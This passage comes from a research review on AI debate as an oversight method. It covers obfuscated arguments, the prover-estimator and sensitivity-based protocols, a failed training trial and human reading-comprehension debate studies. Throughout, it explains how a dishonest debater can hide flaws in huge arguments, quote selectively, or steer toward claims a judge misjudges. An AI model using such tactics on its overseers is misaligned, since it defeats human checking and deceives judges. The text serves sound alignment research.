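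The honest debater knows that these figures are 8 too high in total, but the estimates aren't exact enough to show where the excess is, so they choose a half at random. The dishonest debater then splits the figure for that half in the same way. Each random choice discards about half of the remaining errors. After three choices, about one of the eight errors is left, and the chance that it survives ten more choices is again about 1 in 1,024. By the time the intervals are short enough to count exactly, the dishonest debater's figure is probably correct.

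### The physics trees

The physics puzzles mattered more, since the team chose them to resemble the questions people would want to settle. Barnes and Christiano drew obfuscated argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

Each claim in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to show that its own dishonest answer is the better one. In one tree, answering yes to two questions is supposed to show that something speeds up. The argument has a flaw if one of these inferences fails, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by going through every claim. At every early branch,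 it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

For comparison, they drew parts of two honest trees. In the unfinished one, which had about 30 claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a leaf. That is hard even for a single claim, and the uncertainty adds up across a tree. If errors are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 claims can be only 74% sure that they are all true, and only 55% sure with 60 claims.

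One of the honest trees, for a puzzle called "Three bergs", had more than 20 claims when only one of its branches had reached a leaf. Whoever drew it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support one particular claim, and expected the honest side to lose if the debate ended there, even though its answer was correct. The honest debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and its buoyancy in both water and air.

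The structured rules did not cause the problem, since Barnes and Christiano also give examples from free-text debates, where liars may need such arguments less. In one of these debates, one debater explains an argument while the other questions it, and then they swap roles.

### Why the dishonest tree doesn't stand out

A judge might distrust an argument that nobody would have used to reach the answer. An obfuscated argument fits this description, because the dishonest debater constructs it to support a conclusion they know is false. But an honest debater may also have to give an argument that looks nothing like their own reasoning. An experienced physicist, for example, often solves a problem with shortcuts and intuitions, and in a debate they have to justify each shortcut to a layperson or do without it.

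Honest arguments can also become long and depend on many steps, as the partial trees show, so length doesn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would reject true conclusions along with false ones.

An expert may sense that something is wrong with an argument even if she can't locate the flaw. Barnes told Filan that a debate about mechanics might strike her as a bit fishy, because arguments about energy are generally simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would be in that second position in any debate worth having, since they would need the debate because they didn't know the subject.

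### What debate can still settle

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can't reliably find flaws, judges can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion stays correct unless it has many flaws. Later work calls this second property stability.

The difference in cost is large. If a fraction $f$ of the steps are wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one mistake is

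$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Suppose an argument fails only if at least 5% of its steps are wrong. If it has failed, a debater who checks 45 steps at random has a 90% chance of finding a mistake, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion. If a single wrong step among 1,024 is enough to make the argument fail, the debater has to check about 922 different steps for the same chance.

This is much less than debate can achieve in theory. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the NEXP result assumes, but they had hoped that capable AI systems could represent a huge argument cleverly enough to guide the judge to the part that mattered without going through the rest. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". If the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are those whose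 full argument the honest debater could have written down.

Debate might still help people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but Barnes and Christiano thought these arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were small or robust enough.

The researchers admitted that a limit stated in terms of MA might seem academic, but believed it had caused serious problems in the human debates. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check step by step. The expert's argument is short because it relies on concepts the layperson doesn't have. The expert may also trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

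Barnes and Christiano used this to describe two conditions that together would cause the problem for an AI system. First, the system has learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly, but someone can build an obfuscated argument whose structure is so different from those concepts that they don't help find the flaw. Second, the system can't defend the true answer convincingly. Perhaps every argument that people can follow is too long and unwieldy for the system to check, or perhaps it could find a flaw in such an argument if there were one, but can't convince the judge of this.

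### Knowledge that comes from experience

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether an approach based on energy or one based on forces usually works better for a certain kind of physics problem. Neither has a proof, only a memory of which approach tended to work on the many problems they have solved.

Barnes told Filan that in an ordinary debate, a debater could claim that the approach worked well on the first half of their past examples and that it worked well on the second half, then invite the opponent to challenge whichever claim was false. But a system that learns efficiently keeps each rule of thumb and discards the records of how well it worked on each example, so neither debater knows which half to challenge. The dispute has the structure of an obfuscated argument, even if both debaters are sincere.

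The team proposed adding a method that Christiano was developing, known as learning the prior or imitative generalisation. Barnes explained it with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs is standing in snow, a model trained in the usual way may learn to recognise snow and then fail to identify a husky on grass.

Under the proposal, a computer searches for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly. People also judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves. Someone who has never heard of huskies but knows what dogs are will find "grey, fluffy and like a wolf" more plausible than "has snow in the picture". People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns from those labels. For harder subjects, the instructions might be too long for anyone to read, but debates could help people assess them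 one part at a time.

This would let a debater refer to a rule that people had already checked against the evidence, instead of defending it from scratch in every debate. But Barnes said the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. A computer would have to be able to improve the instructions almost as easily as it improves a neural network, and people would still have to be able to understand them.

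She also saw some reason for optimism about debate. People may be bad at explaining their intuitions partly because they have had little use for a record of their reasoning. A model trained on debates would be rewarded for explaining itself, so its reasoning might become easier for both it and the judge to follow.

### Objections and replies

One reader of the December 2020 report suggested that, when the honest debater suspects an obfuscated argument, the next debate should be about whether it is one. Barnes called this "the obvious next step", but she expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. This feeling may be good evidence, but it comes from patterns in past cases, which debate is bad at checking. The dishonest debater could also claim that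 a long honest argument is obfuscated.

If both sides wrote out their complete arguments first, each debater could search the other's text for an unsupported step and wouldn't have to guess which branch to follow. But this works only for arguments short enough to write down, so debate under this rule can't solve problems outside the complexity class MA.

Another reader doubted that most bad arguments fail in this way. People who disagree about religion or politics tend to have whole sets of beliefs that support each other, so each side can use other beliefs to dismiss an objection. They will never go through each other's proofs and agree on which steps are valid. This may well describe most public arguments, but it is a different problem from obfuscation. The team deliberately chose questions on which anyone who understood the subject would agree, and an obfuscated argument can defeat an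 honest debater even on those questions.

The problem also arises in iterated distillation and amplification, another of Christiano's proposals for training AI systems, which has no opposing debaters. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for a model to answer, and a new model learns to imitate the result. Barnes said that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument would be a split that includes questions the model can't answer. One can't always tell a split that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to the right answer without going through the entire tree of questions.

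One reader raised a more basic doubt about the evidence from the physics trees. In the example with the ball, the honest debater had given the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, so the debater's knowledge of physics had not helped to find the mistake. The reader wondered how hard the flaw was to find, and whether this was peculiar to physics.

The team had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so it did not know whether a physicist seeing them for the first time would have found the flaws quickly. Barnes told Filan that nobody had "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can reliably produce such arguments. The researchers had written and examined a number of them, and it seemed to them that a person could get good at producing more with practice. Barnes did not think others necessarily had to be convinced by this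 evidence, though she remained pessimistic herself.

A study with outside experts would help, but it might understate the danger because, as Barnes pointed out, people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models could be. She also corrected the reader's summary of the finding, which had required that the argument not look suspicious. It only has to look unsuspicious to the judge, so an expert who sees through the trick still loses if they can't explain it.

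In the 2024 discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suspected that people might be able to construct such arguments only in particular circumstances, which researchers might be able to identify. The dishonest debater has to spread a small chance of error over a great many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, and she suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see what makes it difficult. Even for a skill learned purely from examples, such as translation, she thought it might be hard to construct a lie that didn't soon lead to a contradiction.

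Irving replied that weak versions of the problem are probably common. Someone asked to find the best of something may give the best answer they have found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, an opponent with more time or computing power can find the better answer, so researchers could give one side more resources and see whether the verdict changes. With prime factors, though, extra effort yields nothing until the factor is found. Irving thought researchers would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with additional structure, which a protocol could then exploit.

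## Protocols that remove the advantage of hidden flaws

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a very large argument only if it would still hold with a few mistakes in it. Computer scientists have since designed debate rules around this restriction and proved what the rules achieve. The newest rules let an honest debater beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, but they also make honest debaters lose some debates in which everything they said was true.

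### Completeness and soundness

In these proofs, Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it. A protocol has completeness if an honest Alice can defend a correct claim whatever Bob does. It has soundness if an honest Bob can defeat a false claim whatever Alice does. Because chance may play a part, the formal definition uses two probabilities, $c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s$:

- If the claim is true and Alice is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at least $c$.
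- If the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most $s$.

The gap between $c$ and $s$ can be small, because repeating the debate widens it. If the right side wins 60% of debates, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

A judge can get completeness alone by accepting every argument, or soundness alone by rejecting every argument. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to get both, because judges lose soundness if they accept long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, and completeness if they reject them all.

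The 2018 proposal had both properties in theory, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. The later proofs are meant to preserve both properties when the honest debater's computing power is limited.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed the advantage of hidden flaws by having one debater write out the whole argument. The other debater names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

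In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions are to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods, but what counts as a clear flaw is a matter of opinion. When she leaves a study out, she also predicts the chance that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes the prediction, human raters judge that one study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. Her other predictions require no human time.

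In an argument with a million steps, Alice could skew every prediction by a millionth and perhaps change the conclusion, although no single step would look wrong. The theorem therefore covers only arguments in which small errors have a limited effect on the conclusion. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\delta$, for some fixed $K$. The number of human judgements then depends on $K^2$.

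The number of human answers is fixed but can still be very large. With $K = 1$, the constants in the paper's protocol require roughly 20 million answers to the one disputed question, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The researchers also checked a version of the proof by computer, with different constants.

The more serious limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that argument might be as long as all the text a model was trained on, even if the model has learned shortcuts that let it answer quickly.

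Recursion would let Alice skip most of the writing. Suppose her short argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. If she explains only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob has to know which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument he doesn't.

The post explores letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, she claims that a huge number has no prime factor in any of many intervals. Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the result. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she again claims to know that the intervals contain none.

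This works only if Bob can produce questions that look like the ones in the debate and whose answers he knows. For some problems, producing such questions is as hard as solving the problem itself. A reader also asked why the copy of Alice wouldn't say that it doesn't know. According to the reply, that answer should count against Alice only if the two questions are equally hard, and nobody knew how to make that idea precise. The researchers had also found a different protocol with better properties, according to the same reply.

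### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published that protocol in June 2025. Bob no longer chooses which claim to attack. He is an estimator, who says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice is the prover, and has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
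2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into sub-claims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob estimates the sub-claims. He gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers, since some sub-claims may depend on others.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each sub-claim a provisional answer, and together they make the main claim true (1) or false (0). Alice's score depends on how far this result is from Bob's earlier probability.
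5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the claim for the next round, where she again says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability is from that verdict.

If Bob's earlier probability was $\hat p$ and there are $k$ rounds to go, Alice scores

$$\rho^{-k} \times a \times (\text{result} - \hat p),$$

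where $a$ is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. The number $\rho$ is greater than 1, so the stakes rise each round and are highest when a person decides.

In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge. As in cross-examination, the copy can't adapt the evidence to how the debate has gone.

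Suppose Alice truthfully says that a program works and offers three tests as evidence, any two of which would be enough. The program passes all three. For this argument $\rho$ can be 1.5. There is one round of splitting, then a person checks one test. Bob can be honest, or he can say at first that there is only a 30% chance that the program works:

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Mismatch between rounds | Human check | Alice's expected total |
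|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 100%, each test 100% | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Program 30%, each test 90% | 0.133 | 0.448 | 0.100 | 0.681 |
| Program 30%, each test 36% | 0.133 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.770 |

In the second row, Bob gives nearly honest estimates for the tests. If each test has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability that at least two pass is 97%. This is inconsistent with his 30% for the program, and Alice, who said that 30% was too low, earns the difference. In the third row, Bob keeps his estimates consistent by lying about the tests too. This lowers Alice's opening reward, but Bob loses more later, when a person checks one of the tests.

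### Why Bob doesn't need to find the flaw

Suppose Alice is lying and splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to choose one to attack and would have a one in ten chance of picking the false one.

Here, he says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, each with equal probability. That gives every sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison between rounds. She then has to pick a sub-claim and say that 90% is too low or too high. If she says too low and a person checks the claim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time:

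$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero. She could beat Bob's estimates only if she knew where the flaw was, and then the argument wouldn't be obfuscated.

The combinations in step 3 matter. If Bob had given each sub-claim a 90% probability, independent of the others, the chance that all ten were true would have been 35%, and Alice could have profited from the difference between that 35% and his 0% for the main claim.

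In prover-estimator debate, what Bob knows is enough to win. Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters knew as much as he does, but this knowledge was almost useless under the rules of their experiments.

For more complicated lies, the proof has to show that Bob can always find suitable estimates without much more computing power than Alice has. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations equally likely. The proof adjusts his estimates whenever a test built from Alice's abilities can tell them from the truth, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

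The limit on Bob's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

### Stability and who moves first

An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. Take an argument whose sub-claims have certain true answers, and any set of estimates that gives each answer at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong:

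$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ wrong}) \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\epsilon.$$

Without stability, a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates as an honest one. Suppose the rules are designed for $\rho = 4$, and Alice makes a correct two-level argument in which each claim depends on ten sub-claims that must all be true. If Bob is honest, he gives up an opening reward of $4^{-3}$, or about 0.016. If he falsely says that the main claim is wrong, he gives up nothing at first.

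He then says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one, and he splits its 10% chance of being false evenly among the ten claims below it, so each of those is 99% likely to be true. His estimates are consistent throughout, and when a person finds that the last claim is true, he loses only 0.01. He benefits from lying because the argument lets him divide one large error into pieces too small to matter.

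The definition of stability above corrects the one in the original paper, which used conditional probabilities and led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the revised version of July 2026.

The guarantee also depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy, the other responds to it, and neither can do better in their role. Alice has to commit first, because the proof builds Bob's estimates in response to a particular Alice. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

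If an argument has $d$ levels, an Alice who is always honest can expect a reward of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. An Alice who answers only a fraction $p$ of questions correctly can expect at most $p$ times that amount, plus a small error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, but the differences would be small. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a perfect Alice earns about 0.0039 per debate, and one who is wrong about 10% of questions earns at most about 0.0035, plus the error.

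These are averages over many questions. Under the theorem, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium, but the judge may not be able to recognise a false answer to a particular one.

### How much the protocol changes

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, and Barnes was one of the first to reply. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. (The revised version kept it.)

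Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, asked her why. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, in which case he thought the result should still be new to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might have thought the proof that a suitable Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem, since one can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original report.

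She seems to be right about this, and the paper largely agrees with her. It says the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both to be safe. The paper's advance is showing that rejecting unstable arguments is enough. Even if a stable argument is enormous and Alice hides a flaw in it as well as she can, an honest Bob with comparable computing power will still do well on average.

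Barnes also called the definition of stability "pretty strong", because it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was describing the original definition, but the corrected one treats such arguments in much the same way. Another reader gave a statistical example. If men and women were equally likely to be the larger of a random pair, the largest person alive could be either sex, but a slight change in those odds would make one sex far more likely.

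The disagreement is therefore about how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving pointed to cases with many independent pieces of evidence, where a few can fail without changing the result. The judge must be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she said counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation.

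Pfau proposed testing this with debaters who have read a mathematics textbook. They would argue, before a judge who hasn't read it, about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to explain why the book's proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence of that.

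Another objection was that if human judges consistently get certain kinds of claim wrong, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims, and Bob loses whether he predicts the truth or the mistaken verdict. Irving agreed that this was a big problem. He thought changes to the protocol might reduce it, but said some biases would make even a complete check of every claim unsafe.

### A first attempt at training

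Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play Alice and Bob. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The researchers updated Bob after every iteration and Alice after every fifth, so that she would be the leader. They trained Bob with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. For comparison, they ran debates on 300 questions without training.

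Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and his scores varied widely between iterations. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. The largest took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to complete 120 iterations.

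In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou concluded that this kind of training can't turn the theory's incentives into learned behavior, and that lack of scale doesn't fully explain the failure. Their evidence about scale is thin, because they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their own limitations, and the theorem assumes an Alice who knows the answers to her sub-claims. According to the abstract, the players learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, but Alice barely changed, so she can't have learned much about exploiting him.

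The experiment also departed from the protocol by scoring Bob on the true answers to sub-claims. Under the protocol, a person checks only the last claim, because the others may be too hard for anyone to check. No debate contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the results don't show whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. They suggest, though, that getting models to make sensible sub-claims is a separate problem, which the proofs assume is solved.

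### Testing how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors, without estimating anything. He can do this without knowing whether any of her claims are true.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Both debaters have agreed on the rule that combines the answers, and if her answers don't support her claim, she loses.
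2. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above a limit $\rho$ that everyone knows in advance, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The next round is about that sub-claim.
4. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

Suppose the claim is that most of the published papers on some question support a certain conclusion. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion really has the support of less than half, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she counts as supporting her, and his chance of picking a paper she has lied about is at least

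$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, so $\rho = 4$.

Suppose instead that there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the conclusion. If one of the 50 doesn't, the majority disappears. Bob would catch that one lie only 2% of the time, and the sensitivity is 50. Under a limit of 4, he can win by pointing out that the sensitivity is too high, without looking at any of the papers, even if Alice has counted correctly.

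Mathematicians call this measure fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Every set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. Under this condition, he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and that sum is the sensitivity:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such set } S.$$

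Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so her wrong answers form one of these sets. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires both a particular premise and the support of a majority of 99 papers, and she says that 66 support her. The premise gets a weight of 1. Reversing 17 of the 66 papers would end the majority, so each of them gets a weight of 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so Bob examines the premise about one time in five. An argument can therefore depend on a crucial point and still be fairly stable, as long as there aren't many such points.

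### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

A wrong answer by Alice survives each round with a probability of at least $1/\rho$, in the sense that the next claim is also one she has answered wrongly. After $d$ rounds, she is caught with a probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, a dishonest Alice has a 1 in 64 chance of losing a debate. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a dishonest one. Over 147 debates on the same question, a dishonest Alice would lose at least once about 90% of the time. By comparison, if each claim had 99 sub-claims, a complete check would involve 970,299 claims.

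The sensitivity makes an enormous difference to these numbers:

| Each claim depends on | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one round | In three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favour | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 99 steps that must all be right | 99 | 1% | 1 in 970,299 |

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For a judge and an honest Bob to reach the right answer with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, they need at least

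$$(1 - 2\epsilon)\rho^d$$

verdicts, where $\rho$ is now the lowest sensitivity at any split in the argument. For an error rate of 10%, three rounds and a sensitivity of 4, this comes to 52. The bound holds even if they can see the whole argument from the start.

The proof constructs a lie that is hard to find. Whatever questions the judge tends to ask, there is a set of answers that the judge rarely checks but that would change the conclusion if reversed. Alice hides her errors in this set, so the judge sees the same verdicts as in an honest debate unless one of the questions falls within it.

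Going beyond this limit would require knowing more about how the judge reaches verdicts. Some of the strongest results on checking proofs rely on having the exact procedure that decides whether a step is right, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could obtain this for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), drops the second debater and has the judge question a single expert. But one of its methods needs a computation that stays correct when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, which is another form of stability, and the other needs human judgements to follow a special algebraic pattern.

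The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of to an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both players, the best choice whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. This should make training more stable, although nobody seems to have tried it.

### What happens to honest arguments

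When every step of an argument must be right, an error in any one of them is enough to overturn the conclusion, so each step gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity equals the number of steps. Bob can then do no better than pick a step at random, with equal probability for each, which he could have done without the calculation.

The formal-logic example of an obfuscated argument splits every claim into two that must both be true. Its sensitivity is 2 at each split, so the chance of catching the lie after ten rounds is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, the same as the honest debater's chance under the old rules. A limit below 2 would stop the dishonest argument at the first split, but it would also stop every honest proof that has two necessary steps.

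Even the count of primes, the standard illustration of how debate works, has this structure, because a total of eight is right only if both halves of the range have the right count. A Bob who can count primes doesn't need to pick a half at random and can go straight to the half with the wrong count if the limit allows the split. The random choice only guarantees a minimum chance of finding the error for a Bob who doesn't know where it is.

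Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. This defence is reasonable for a survey of scientific papers but less convincing for mathematics, where long chains of necessary steps are normal and can be completely reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs of their mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

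The physics puzzles fit neither category well. Their arguments are in ordinary language, so a computer can't check them, but they often consist of a few ideas that are all necessary. The argument about melting ice needs only two ideas, which is manageable, but Barnes and Christiano's honest trees already had 20 or 30 claims before they were finished. The debater could perhaps add independent support, such as an experiment with a glass of water or an argument about energy. Nobody has redrawn the trees to see whether this would make them stable enough.

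The proofs also assume that the judge is always right about the last claim. Suppose a judge rejects 2% of true claims and accepts 2% of false ones. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice would lose 2% of her debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 3.5%. A single loss would no longer prove that Alice was dishonest, and it would take roughly a thousand debates to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. If Alice knew which false claims the judge tended to accept, she could build her argument so that its errors led to those claims.

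These guarantees are all theorems about idealised players, who always know whether their own sub-claims are true or can calculate the exact probabilities. No one appears to have published a trial in which people debate under the prover-estimator or sensitivity rules. Irving wrote in 2025 that he hoped for more debate experiments with people, and that most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and a requirement that they almost always reach the right answer, as in her own experiments.

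## Selective evidence when the judge cannot read the source

After the OpenAI experiments, researchers at New York University moved human debate from physics puzzles to short stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has either not read it or only had time to skim it. A dishonest debater may need only a few well-chosen sentences from the story, rather than a misleading argument about physics, if the judge never sees the others.

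The stories come from QuALITY, the collection that Guan and Hou later used to train models. Most are science fiction and about 5,000 words long. The researchers kept two of the four answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question asks for the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The expert who defended the wrong answer quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. No short quotation can prove that they are missing, so a judge who can't read the story must take one expert's word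 for it or notice that the other never quotes a line about bounty hunters.

### Two studies that found no benefit

Before running full debates, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a pair of opposing arguments helps judges at all. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they hired 14 experienced writers. Each defended an answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended. The bonus for a wrong answer was 50 cents, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

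The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, enough time to skim the whole story but not to read it properly. The researchers compared three versions of the task, in which judges saw the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

Judges were more accurate with quotations, but adding arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

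Judges also favoured arguments for reasons unrelated to truth. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every extra quotation about 4.2 points. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Ignoring the arguments made no clear difference to their accuracy.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out what was wrong with the other side's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by having writers rebut each of the existing arguments. The researchers selected the best 16 of 32 trial judges and gave them five minutes per verdict. Judges could decline to answer,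 and they later changed the bonuses so that answering was financially worthwhile only if a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%.

| What judges saw besides the story | Answering pays if | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
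| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either set of bonuses. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers rated a sample, every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the other side.

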